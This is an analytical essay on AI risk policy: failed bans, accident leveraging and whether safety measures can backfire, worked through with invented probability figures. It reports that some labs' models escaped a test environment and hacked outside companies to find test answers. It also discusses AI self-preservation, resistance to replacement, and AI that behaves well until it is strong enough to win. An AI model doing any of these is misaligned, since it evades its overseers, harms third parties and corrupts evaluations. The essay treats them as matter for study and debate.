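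AI may in one respect be more vulnerable than nuclear power to a failed ban, because a secret AI project could make great progress during the ban while safety work is stalled, whereas an old reactor does not become more powerful. How serious this is depends on how the ban is designed and how it fails. If legislators vote a bill down, oversight research is not interrupted. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that careful controls on powerful chips could let relatively safe research continue, which might include research on oversight.

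The story about hostility is weaker. It resembles Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Punishing people for a failed ban would not undo the attempt, so most goals would give an AI no reason to do it. An AI might have a reason to act against people if it expected them to try again or to shut it down. But it could expect that even without a failed ban, because calls for a ban are already public.

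A ban might suit some AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues mention the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that AI systems will not want to improve themselves, and they imagine such systems persuading people to ban research on improving AI. An AI that expected a more powerful successor to replace it might also favor a ban.

Even a hostile AI would not necessarily destroy humanity. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power, but that this is not enough to show they will destroy humanity. An AI might want some power without wanting it at any cost. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, and people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that AI would be more dangerous if people constantly destroyed and replaced it, took the products of its work and frustrated most of its goals.

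Their reply divides the danger into three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both are true. A failed ban mainly affects the second. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI seeks power and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does and people treat it badly. If a failed ban raises the chance of bad treatment from 40% to 50%, the chance of catastrophe by this route rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.5 percentage points. The effect could be larger, but only if a failed ban raised the chance of bad treatment by much more than this, or if an AI that seeks power were much more likely to respond with violence.

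### Putting the attempt into the formula

Grossi holds that the four-layer model does not really represent this uncertainty. The formula itself is correct for any four events, however strongly they affect one another, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. If a failed ban makes alignment harder, the term for alignment is larger, and P(doom) rises with it.

The ban layer can fail because governments never attempt a ban or because they attempt one and fail. The terms for alignment and oversight are averages over these two cases, so a government cannot tell from them, or from a single P(doom) figure, whether to attempt a ban.

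To compare the options, one can apply the formula to each in turn. Suppose there is a 50% chance that technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, whatever governments do. If they do not attempt a ban, assume that there will be none, so that this layer is certain to fail. If alignment and oversight then each have a 50% chance of working, the risk is:

P(doom without an attempt) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

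Suppose that an attempt would produce a lasting ban with probability q. If it fails, alignment has a 60% chance of failing and oversight a 70% chance, because of the effects that Grossi describes. The risk is then:

P(doom with an attempt) = 0.5 × (1 − q) × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 × (1 − q)

The attempt reduces the risk only if 0.21 × (1 − q) is below 0.125, so q must exceed about 40.5%. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt lowers the risk from 12.5% to 10.5%. With a 30% chance, it raises the risk to 14.7%.

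The technical plateau does not affect the threshold, since it multiplies both sides by 0.5. The threshold depends on how much more dangerous a failed attempt makes the world than no attempt. The table shows the threshold under some other assumptions, including the small effect of hostility worked out earlier.

| Effect of a failed attempt | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Attempt reduces the risk if q exceeds |
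|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Slightly more hostile AI | 51.5% | 50% | 2.9% |
| Outdated oversight | 50% | 70% | 28.6% |
| Both layers weaker, as in the main example | 60% | 70% | 40.5% |
| Disaster certain if AI becomes extremely powerful | 100% | 100% | 75% |

If hostility were the only problem, even a ban with little chance of success would be worth attempting. With these numbers, outdated oversight matters much more than hostility. Even in the worst case, where a failed attempt guarantees disaster unless technical barriers prevent it, an attempt with more than a 75% chance of success would reduce the risk. These thresholds concern only survival, and a government would also have to consider the benefits of powerful AI, which a successful ban would prevent.

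Using the averaged terms can reverse the advice. In the main example with q at 30%, a forecaster who thinks governments are as likely to attempt a ban as not has a P(doom) of 13.6%, the average of 14.7% and 12.5%. The four terms of the formula are then 0.5 for the technical plateau, 0.85 for the ban, about 0.541 for alignment and about 0.591 for oversight.

Suppose an adviser takes these terms and changes only the one for the ban, setting it to 0.7 for an attempt and 1 for no attempt. An attempt actually increases the risk from 12.5% to 14.7%, but the adviser's results are 11.2% with an attempt and 16% without, so it appears to reduce the risk by almost a third. The adviser has spread the damage from a failed attempt over both options, although only an attempt can cause it.

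Cappelen and colleagues partly anticipated this. They suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom conditional on a safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall probability, because it would reflect the effects of a choice without assuming which choice people will make. They do not calculate any such probabilities, so Grossi is right that their estimates do not show what a failed ban would do. However, the model can account for a failed ban once each term refers to a particular option.

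These separate terms must also describe what an attempt would cause, not what it would indicate. The 60% and 70% in the example therefore apply to the same circumstances in which doing nothing would lead to failure rates of 50%. Option uncertainty affects these figures most.

### How a failed attempt could reduce the risk

Many people think q is low. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who agrees that stopping or pausing is infeasible should set q close to zero. An attempt would then be worth making for the sake of survival only if the failure itself did some good.

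A failed ban might still buy time. The four-layer model counts a ban as successful only if it protects humanity for thousands of years, so one that held for a century would count as a failure, though most people would call it a success. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the successful restrictions they cite on other technologies has lasted a thousand years. In their replies to critics, they also observe that unrest over automation has tended to delay new machinery rather than stop it for good. A ban on powerful AI may likewise be more likely to delay it than to halt it permanently.

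Whether a delay helps depends on what people do with it. Suppose researchers used the time to reduce the chance that alignment fails and the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 45% each. The risk would then be 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 10.1%, even if the ban was certain to collapse. But if the ban prevented researchers from studying the systems they would later have to control, the delay might help little.

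A delay would have some value even if it did not change the final result. Cappelen and colleagues note that if every layer is going to fail, it is better for them to fail later. P(doom) does not reflect this, because it is the same whether destruction comes in ten years or in a thousand.

A failed attempt could also leave useful institutions behind. The US bill would keep its temporary pause in force until a new regulator was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models. If the permanent ban later collapsed, the regulator might survive, along with inspectors who knew how to examine advanced systems. International negotiations could have a similar result. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (a Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*), sees little hope at present of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development, but considers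 a new international body for AI standards realistic. Governments that tried for a treaty and failed might settle for such a body. They might also trust one another less, which would make even a standards body harder to set up.

A bill that never becomes law can still have political effects. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that even if the proposal fails, it shows that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. Legislators may find it easier to pass weaker measures if the bill attracts support, but they may conclude that the issue is not worth their time if it loses badly.

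Governments could also wait and attempt a ban later, when they know more about the danger. Cappelen and colleagues warn of points of no return, since each year of development makes society more dependent on AI and a ban harder to achieve. If so, waiting would reduce q. An early attempt avoids this, but if it fails because few people yet see the danger, it may discredit a better-prepared attempt a few years later. The main example compares an attempt with no attempt at all, so it would need a third option to represent a later attempt.

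A model leaves out these differences if it uses the same two chances, one of alignment failing and one of oversight failing, for every failed attempt at a ban. The next table lists three failed attempts separately, again with invented numbers. The last column gives the chance that alignment and oversight both fail if technical barriers do not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.

| Result of attempting a ban | Probability | Chance that alignment and oversight both fail |
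|---|---|---|
| The ban lasts | 20% | Does not arise |
| It holds for decades, then collapses | 30% | 16% |
| Legislators reject it, with no further effects | 30% | 25% |
| Secret laboratories evade it | 20% | 42% |

The last column averages 20.7% if a lasting ban counts as zero. Halving this to account for the technical plateau gives a risk of about 10.4%, compared with 12.5% without an attempt. On these figures, the attempt is worthwhile even though its 20% chance of lasting success is only half the threshold in the main example.

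But this result is sensitive to how a ban is likely to fail. If the chance of evasion by secret laboratories is 40% and the chance of a long delay is only 10%, the risk rises to about 13%, and the attempt does slightly more harm than good. The chance of a lasting ban is 20% in both versions, so two governments could agree on how likely a ban is to succeed and still disagree about whether to attempt one.

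## Preventing an accident that might have led to a ban

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. An accident could convince people that AI is dangerous and give rival governments an obvious capability to prohibit together. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in a 2024 interview that "right now, we don't have an emergency," which a serious accident would change. Much AI safety work aims to prevent accidents, but its effects are in doubt if preventing an accident might also prevent a lasting ban.

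They illustrate the problem with a story called the Crucial Scenario. A very powerful AI system could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Since the city is unharmed, nobody halts the development of AI. Some years later, laboratories release a system that can bypass the safety technology, and it destroys humanity. Without the safety technology, the city would have been lost, but the shock might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

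Cappelen and colleagues contrast accident prevention, their term for the usual approach to safety, with accident leveraging, which means working to ensure that an accident or near-accident results in a ban on dangerous research. The two approaches may favour different kinds of regulation. A licensing system aims to prevent accidents by allowing laboratories to release only models that have passed safety checks. A liability system, which makes laboratories pay for the damage afterwards, is less likely to prevent accidents, so supporters of accident leveraging may have a reason to prefer it. They should also blame the whole industry for an accident, not just a few bad companies.

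Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect is hard to estimate, that preventing a particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and that prevention avoids the accident's direct harm. They do not conclude that people should let any given accident happen, and in their replies to critics they add that the proposal does not support causing accidents.

The doubt here is option uncertainty, though they do not use the term. Engineers might know exactly what a system would do to a city without knowing how governments would respond. If the engineers prevent the accident, nobody will find out how governments would have responded.

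### How much would an accident have to help?

A simple formula shows what the comparison depends on. Let h be the harm from the accident as a share of the loss from extinction, d the later risk of extinction if there is no effective ban, and Δb the amount by which the accident would raise the chance of an effective ban. Letting the accident happen costs h and lowers the later risk by Δb × d. On expected deaths alone, prevention is better if:

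Δb × d < h

Suppose the accident would kill one million of the world's eight billion people, so h is 0.0125%, and d is 20%. Prevention is better only if Δb is below 0.0625 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600. If the accident would raise the chance of a ban by a full percentage point, it would kill one million people but save 16 million on average.

The table gives the threshold for other accidents. Prevention is better if Δb is below the figure shown.

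| Deaths in the accident | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0125 points | 0.000625 points |
| 1 million | 1.25 points | 0.0625 points |
| 100 million | Prevention is always better | 6.25 points |

If the accident would kill a larger share of humanity than the later risk, no ban could make up for it. For smaller accidents the thresholds are very low, and lower still if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. The thresholds are the same for safety work that only makes an accident less likely, because such work reduces the harm and the chance of a resulting ban in the same proportion.

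### Why a low threshold does not settle the matter

With a threshold so close to zero, the choice depends largely on whether Δb is positive, and it may not be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes almost everything. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so an accident that makes them fear disaster more does little to change the advantage of going first. If each believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the accident speeds up the race. The exception is an accident severe enough to bring in outside measures, such as making developers liable for damage. Cappelen and colleagues rely on a response of this kind, so the model does not refute them, but it suggests that an accident may make things worse if governments fail to act.

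Suppose that an accident that kills a million people would change the chance of a ban by one percentage point, but we don't know whether Δb is positive or negative. With d at 20%, letting the accident happen leads to fewer expected deaths than preventing it if the probability that Δb is positive is above about 53%. Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish 50% from 55% on such a question, whereas the million deaths from the accident are certain.

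The formula also assumes that an effective ban removes all of the later risk. A ban adopted out of fear might end when the fear fades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats an absence of AI incidents as only weak evidence for relaxing limits on AI development, because it does not show that unrestricted development would be safe. The public may treat it as stronger evidence, and a ban that works will prevent the kind of accident that created support for it. If the ban collapsed after a few decades and reduced the later risk only from 20% to 18%, the threshold for Δb would be ten times as high, at 0.625 percentage points. If the collapse left oversight methods outdated, the accident could even increase the later risk.

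Prevention may also build skills. In the Crucial Scenario, the technology that saves the city is useless against the later system, but this is an assumption of the story. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, one of the commentaries on the four-layer model, point out that preventing minor accidents provides insight into how to prevent catastrophic ones. Let s be the resulting reduction in the later risk. If a ban is very unlikely without the accident, prevention is better if:

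Δb × d < h + s

If the lessons reduce the later risk from 20% to 19%, the threshold for Δb rises from 0.0625 to about 5 percentage points. A small gain in skill can therefore matter far more than the accident's direct harm.

But s could be small or even negative. People also learn from accidents that happen, as the US nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island, so s should include only what people learn from preventing an accident beyond what they would have learned from the accident itself. Sterri and Skjelbred also mention the concern that safety work speeds up AI development. Techniques for aligning models with human feedback have arguably helped make the models commercially successful.

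### Accidents and bans in the past

History offers some evidence about Δb. Cappelen and colleagues expect larger accidents to be more likely to cause a ban but less likely to happen. They name two other conditions: AI clearly caused the accident, and a small change to the system could not easily have prevented it. However, their own historical examples suggest that the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether an accident leads to a ban.

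| Case | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg airship fire, 1937 | 36 deaths | Passenger airships disappeared |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | No injuries | Very few new US reactors for decades |
| Car accidents | Over a million deaths a year | No ban, and cars continue to get larger |
| Air pollution | Millions of deaths a year | No systematic ban on polluting devices |

In the two cases where a technology declined after an accident, the accident was probably not the only cause. Airplanes were already overtaking airships in 1937, and US utilities were canceling reactor orders before 1979 as costs rose. Cappelen and colleagues also overstate the case when they write that nobody has built a US nuclear plant from scratch since Three Mile Island. Utilities completed many reactors already under construction, and two new ones at the Vogtle site in Georgia began operating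 in 2023 and 2024. Even if the accident caused the long gap in construction, the effect lasted only decades.

Cars and air pollution kill people a few at a time, in ways the public has come to expect, and most people benefit from driving and industry. Harm from AI could take this form too. A steady number of deaths from faulty medical advice or badly controlled vehicles might lead to repairs and compensation but never to a ban.

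Three Mile Island also suggests that a near-disaster may be enough to lead to a ban, and Cappelen and colleagues make the same point about AI. In the Crucial Scenario, the engineers could therefore stop the system and then publish the evidence of what it was about to do. That would save the city and might still lead to a ban, though probably with a lower chance than if the city were destroyed. If the difference between the two chances exceeded the threshold, losing the city would still result in fewer expected deaths. But publishing the evidence is plainly better than stopping the system quietly if it makes a lasting ban more likely, since no one need die.

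Governments might doubt such evidence. Cappelen and colleagues note that people who want a ban could fake an accident, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly warns that someone could deliberately cause incidents to keep an agreement in force.

### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI incidents have led to restrictions on particular products and to many proposed laws, but not to a US ban on developing more powerful systems. The same study cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Incidents involving malicious actors do not clearly meet Cappelen and colleagues' first condition, because people can blame the user instead of the system. In January 2026, the Philippines joined Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Elon Musk's chatbot Grok after it generated sexualized deepfakes, some of them of children, according to the OECD's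 *Philippines Bans Grok AI Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). These blocks restricted access to a product but did not restrict research.

More serious incidents came to light in July 2026. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to find the test's answers. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. Anthropic attributed the hacks to a misunderstanding with an outside firm, which had given the models internet access by mistake. Cappelen and colleagues had predicted that people would be tempted to attribute accidents to human error.

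Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late November. The bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

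In September, ten members of the House of Representatives called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked for immediate legislation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. He and the heads of the leading companies then signed an accord that relied mostly on voluntary measures. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a federal law should contain, though 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

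The proposals have become stronger, however. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The article adds that a licensing bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, so companies may have less freedom in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests.

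On June 12, before the July disclosures, the government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models because of security concerns, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone else. The government lifted the ban on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Hugging Face later tried to use Fable and another Anthropic model against OpenAI's intruding models, but both refused, so it used a Chinese model instead. Alex Stamos, an executive at an AI security company, told BTPM that White House restrictions had made US models harder to use for defense. Restrictions can evidently weaken defenders, and a hasty response to an accident could do the same.

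None of this gives a value for Δb. The hacks came within a few months of an election campaign, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and calls from AI companies' leaders for a slowdown, so nobody can tell which bills legislators would have proposed without the hacks. Restrictions can also arise without an accident. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and it stresses concerns about energy and the environment. The hacks killed no one, and an accident that killed a city's population might have a very different effect.

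### Unrest over automation as a trigger

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that a suitable accident will happen in time. Companies could dismiss a small one as a technical fault, and a very large one might come too late for governments to regain control. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was powerful enough to win, giving no warning. Kate Vredenburgh, another commentator on the model, makes a similar point about risks that build up gradually. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from one another, so there were no early failures to prompt stricter rules.

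Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over automation instead. If AI destroyed many jobs quickly, unions and other labor groups in many countries might demand a ban on advanced AI research. Job losses are harder to dismiss as a fault that engineers can fix, and they would concern many people who aren't interested in AI safety. Speed matters because gradual losses give workers time to find other jobs and governments time to calm them with small concessions. The proposal could therefore mean supporting faster automation and opposing policies that soften its effects.

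Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power and increase the risk of war. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent the job losses would also have little credibility when they tried to organize the workers. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some people could speed up automation while others build the coalition against it, but they leave open whether this plan would become publicly known and so defeat itself.

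Cappelen and colleagues reply with three doubts. First, unrest over automation has rarely stopped it for good. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline under a law inspired by worries about automation. Second, unrest tends to stay within borders, so a European ban might have no effect on the United States or China, which would gain an economic lead by continuing. Third, rapid automation would bring closer the points of no return that make a ban harder. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether this would outweigh the greater public support for a ban.

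The last doubt means that the same job losses could raise or lower Δb. Governments do not have to speed up automation to learn which effect is stronger. If rapid job losses are coming anyway, campaigners can prepare to use them without adding to the harm.

### Is it wrong to hope for accidents?

The regulator's intentions may matter as well as the expected deaths. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who believes that only an accident could win support for a ban, and who therefore interprets safety rules loosely. This regulator intends some people to suffer harm so that others will benefit, and so appears to use the victims as a mere means. A regulator who kept the rules loose to promote economic growth would not be using them in this way, according to the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only a side effect. But then nobody would be aiming for an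 accident severe enough to cause a ban and mild enough to survive. Vredenburgh concludes that if regulators refuse to use people as a mere means, humanity's survival will depend largely on luck.

Sterri and Skjelbred raise a similar objection. Cappelen and colleagues reply that accident leveraging does not involve allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, even if it makes them more likely. In a loose sense, everyone allows accidents, because no one does everything possible to prevent them. In the stricter sense, a person allows an accident if they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help.

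This defense works better for campaigners than for regulators. A campaigner who drafts a ban and waits for an opportunity has no special duty to inspect AI systems. A regulator does, and Cappelen and colleagues are addressing people who design regulations when they suggest that accident leveraging may favor liability over licensing. A regulator who chose liability because it would allow more accidents would come close to Vredenburgh's example, even without knowing which accident would happen or who would die.

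People who judge policies only by their results may reject the doctrine of double effect. But they would still have to justify accepting a sure loss of life by the accident's effect on the chance of a ban, and the accident might lower that chance. Legislators can avoid most of the conflict by requiring strict testing and preparing a ban to use if testing fails or reveals a near-disaster.

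## A safety measure that postpones failure

In the Crucial Scenario, a safety technology does harm because it prevents an accident that would have led to a ban. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argued that some safety measures could do harm even if no accident led to a ban. If a measure only postpones failure, and AI becomes more powerful in the meantime, the failure will be worse when it comes. They offer this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should therefore be able to say which premise is false.

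### The climber and the chalk

The paper, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, begins with a rock climber. An onlooker is certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. When she is four feet up, she asks the onlooker for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from much higher could kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

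This case rests on three assumptions, and each has a counterpart for AI.

| Assumption | The climber | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is inevitable | She will fall | A safety failure will occur |
| Harm grows with power | The higher she is when she first falls, the worse the result | The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result |
| The measure lets power grow first | With chalk, she will be higher when she first falls | With the measure, AI will be more powerful when it first fails |

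If all three hold, providing the measure is worse than doing nothing. *AI safety* (2025), the journal version, describes such efforts in its abstract as having "negative expected utility".

For the argument to hold, the measure only has to delay failure while AI improves for other reasons. It might also speed up development, since an AI that seems safe will attract more funding. Drivers may respond to safety devices in a similar way. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts that in 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman linked mandatory seat belts to more aggressive driving, which offset some of the protection. Peltzman himself estimated that the offset was almost complete and that safety regulation had therefore not reduced road deaths. But even a complete offset would only make a measure useless, and the argument about the climber requires an offset larger than the protection.

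Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to sterilizing surgical instruments or locking the front door. Sterile instruments do not become more dangerous over time, and a lock does not make later burglaries worse.

They define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which makes the comparison with the climber less comfortable. The onlooker who refuses to give the climber chalk accepts a few broken bones as the milder result, whereas a laboratory that withheld a safety measure for the same reason would be accepting at least 10,000 deaths.

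### Putting the uncertainty back

This story involves no option uncertainty, because the onlooker knows exactly what the chalk would do. A second version is less certain. Failure is still guaranteed, but there may be spikes or pillows at the foot of the rock, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one. The argument then requires only that the measure raises the expected power of AI at the first failure, and that the world is expected to be worse as a result.

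This version allows doubt about how much harm the measure would do, but not about whether it does harm on average, which is what a developer would want to find out. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini made a similar complaint about Inchul Yum's argument that aligning AI would make the world less safe because malicious people could then control it more easily. Kirk-Giannini replied that one should compare each outcome with what would happen without alignment. Many of the harms on Yum's list, such as surveillance, depend on technology that is likely to arrive either way. Yum's list also left out the main harm that alignment is supposed to prevent, a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

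An example with invented numbers shows what such a comparison involves. Suppose that failure costs 4 without the measure. With it, there is a probability s that failure never happens. If failure does happen, it costs 10 with probability m, because AI has become more powerful, and 4 with probability 1 − m. The expected loss with the measure is:

(1 − s) × (10m + 4(1 − m)) = (1 − s)(4 + 6m)

The measure helps if this is below 4.

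| Chance that the measure prevents failure (s) | Loss if m = 0.2 | Loss if m = 0.5 | Loss if m = 1 | The measure helps if m is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 7 | 10 | Never helps |
| 10% | 4.68 | 6.3 | 9 | 7.4% |
| 30% | 3.64 | 4.9 | 7 | 28.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5 | 66.7% |
| 60% | 2.08 | 2.8 | 4 | 100% |

The climber with her chalk is in the top row at m = 1, where the measure raises the loss from 4 to 10. The less certain version stays in the top row but can have any value of m above zero, so the measure always does harm. In the other rows, the measure can raise or lower the expected loss, depending on m. Suppose two engineers agree that a measure has a 30% chance of preventing failure permanently. If one puts m at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.2, the first will calculate that the measure raises the expected loss from 4 to 4.9, and the second that it lowers the loss to 3.64.

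Examining the present system more closely might not settle their disagreement, because the value of m depends on what companies would build once they had the measure and on how long it would keep working. This is option uncertainty, though Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not call it that.

The example also has a worst possible cost, 10, which could stand for extinction. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that chalk adds no danger for a climber who is already high enough to die in a fall. If the harm from AI had a similar ceiling, they say, their argument would apply only up to the point where failure might be fatal. They doubt it does, because AI could enslave and torture people forever instead of killing them.

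If extinction is the worst case, the argument is weakest for the most dangerous systems. Suppose failure without the measure would already mean a loss of 7. A 30% chance of preventing failure then makes the measure at least as good as doing nothing, whatever m is, because the expected loss is at most 0.7 × 10 = 7. If failure would mean a loss of 10 anyway, even a measure with a tiny chance of success would be worth trying, provided that it had no other drawbacks. The authors are not convinced that such a measure is worth trying.

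### Is failure inevitable?

The authors sort replies to their argument into three groups, which they call Optimism, Mitigation and Holism. Optimists deny that failure is inevitable.

According to the paper, expecting fewer disasters is not enough, because a longer wait for the next disaster makes it worse. But this argument accounts only for the severity of the next disaster. If a measure halves the frequency of disasters but makes each one 50% worse, total harm over the same period falls by a quarter.

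The authors take seriously the optimistic view that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Whether failure is inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant 10% risk each year, the chance of avoiding failure for fifty years is about 0.5%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is about 19%.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne name three obstacles to this kind of improvement, including bottlenecking and the Perfection Barrier. Bottlenecking limits reliability because every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as the people who write the code, the regulators who set the rules, or the switch that cuts the power. The Perfection Barrier means that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and it requires a precision that causing damage does not. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard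 can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the middle tenth of the bullseye is harder still by a similar factor.

The remaining obstacle, Equilibrium Fluctuation, is a reply to the optimistic hope that more powerful AI will help to build better safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers this possible, but argues that even if the powers to protect and to harm grow at the same rate, chance will sometimes put harm ahead. It compares this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be the more powerful, but the first time he isn't, there will be a disaster, and the later this happens, the worse the disaster will be.

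Bottlenecking is the most convincing of the three, but it does not show that failure is near. If fallible people and devices keep the risk from falling below 1% a year, failure is certain in the long run but takes a century on average. At 0.1%, it takes a thousand years. An argument based only on how powerful AI is at the time of failure omits the value of this delay.

Engineers in other fields use several safeguards at once because individual parts are unreliable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend the same approach for AI, since they accept that bottlenecks prevent any technique from being arbitrarily reliable. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster.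 If they all fail in the same conditions, the risk is 10%, the same as with just one of them.

Real techniques lie between these extremes. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. These include an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system, and a sudden jump in what AI can do. A shared cause of failure limits how much further safeguards can reduce the risk. If the same careless team installs all ten safeguards and has a 1% chance of making a mistake that disables them all, the risk cannot fall below 1%, however good the techniques are.

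The Perfection Barrier depends on what counts as failure. A powerful system could plausibly kill 10,000 people through clumsiness, but destroying humanity is harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that high cognitive performance alone does not establish that an AI could do it. The system would also have to be deployed in a way that let it act, and then fail or be misused in a particular way, with consequences that led to a permanent catastrophe. Equilibrium Fluctuation assumes that the two powers stay closely matched. If protection gains a growing lead, chance reversals become rarer and may never happen.

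The four-layer model, which Cappelen and Hawthorne later built with Goldstein, does not treat disaster as certain. This does not contradict the climber's story, because the model is about the destruction of humanity and the story is about a first failure, which might be far smaller. Someone can be certain that an event will kill 10,000 people without being certain that one will kill everyone.

### Making the fall less harmful

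Mitigators accept that failure will happen and try to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. The authors give containment and safe ways of interrupting an AI as examples. They think the same three obstacles apply, and that the Perfection Barrier is even higher here. Some harm is easy to cause but extremely hard to reverse, like the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond, and a death can't be reversed at all.

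All this suggests only that mitigation may not work. The paper also argues that mitigation could make things worse, because it is likely to affect when failures happen. If it delays them, the earlier problem returns, because later failures can do more harm. Even if it leaves the average date unchanged, it may spread the possible dates further apart. Suppose that harm equals the square of the number of years before failure. If failure is certain to come in year 5, the harm is 25. If it is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average year is still 5, but the average harm is 34, because failing three years later adds more harm than failing three years earlier avoids.

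This result depends on harm continuing to rise steeply. If harm could not exceed 40, the failure in year 8 would cause a harm of 40 instead of 64, and the average would be 22. Spreading out the dates would then reduce the expected harm.

The paper makes a larger concession about measures that both prevent and mitigate failure. Handles fixed to the rock help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall, so providing them could be a good idea even if she falls from a greater height. In the numerical example, if a measure with s at 0.3 and m at 0.5 also reduced the cost of the worse failure from 10 to 7, the expected loss would fall from 4.9 to 3.85, slightly better than doing nothing.

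Some measures that developers can apply at deployment resemble the handles. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions restricting who has access, limiting what a system can execute, and reviewing its actions. These may prevent some failures and contain others, and they need not make the system less useful. How well they would delay a more powerful system's failure is uncertain, and a developer who has tested them only on weaker models has little evidence about it.

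### After the first failure

Holists look beyond the first failure and deny that a worse first failure means a worse world. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe them as challenging the third assumption, but a holist can agree that the measure makes AI more powerful when it first fails.

In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it would raise the death toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but one should still save it because the total death toll would fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

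The authors reply that the future of AI is less certain than this. A superintelligent AI might ignore people, as people mostly ignore ants. The destruction of the village might also lead the town to improve its defenses. By their figures, leaving the city aside, sacrificing the village would save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of losing the town by more than 2,000 in 30,000, or about 6.7 percentage points.

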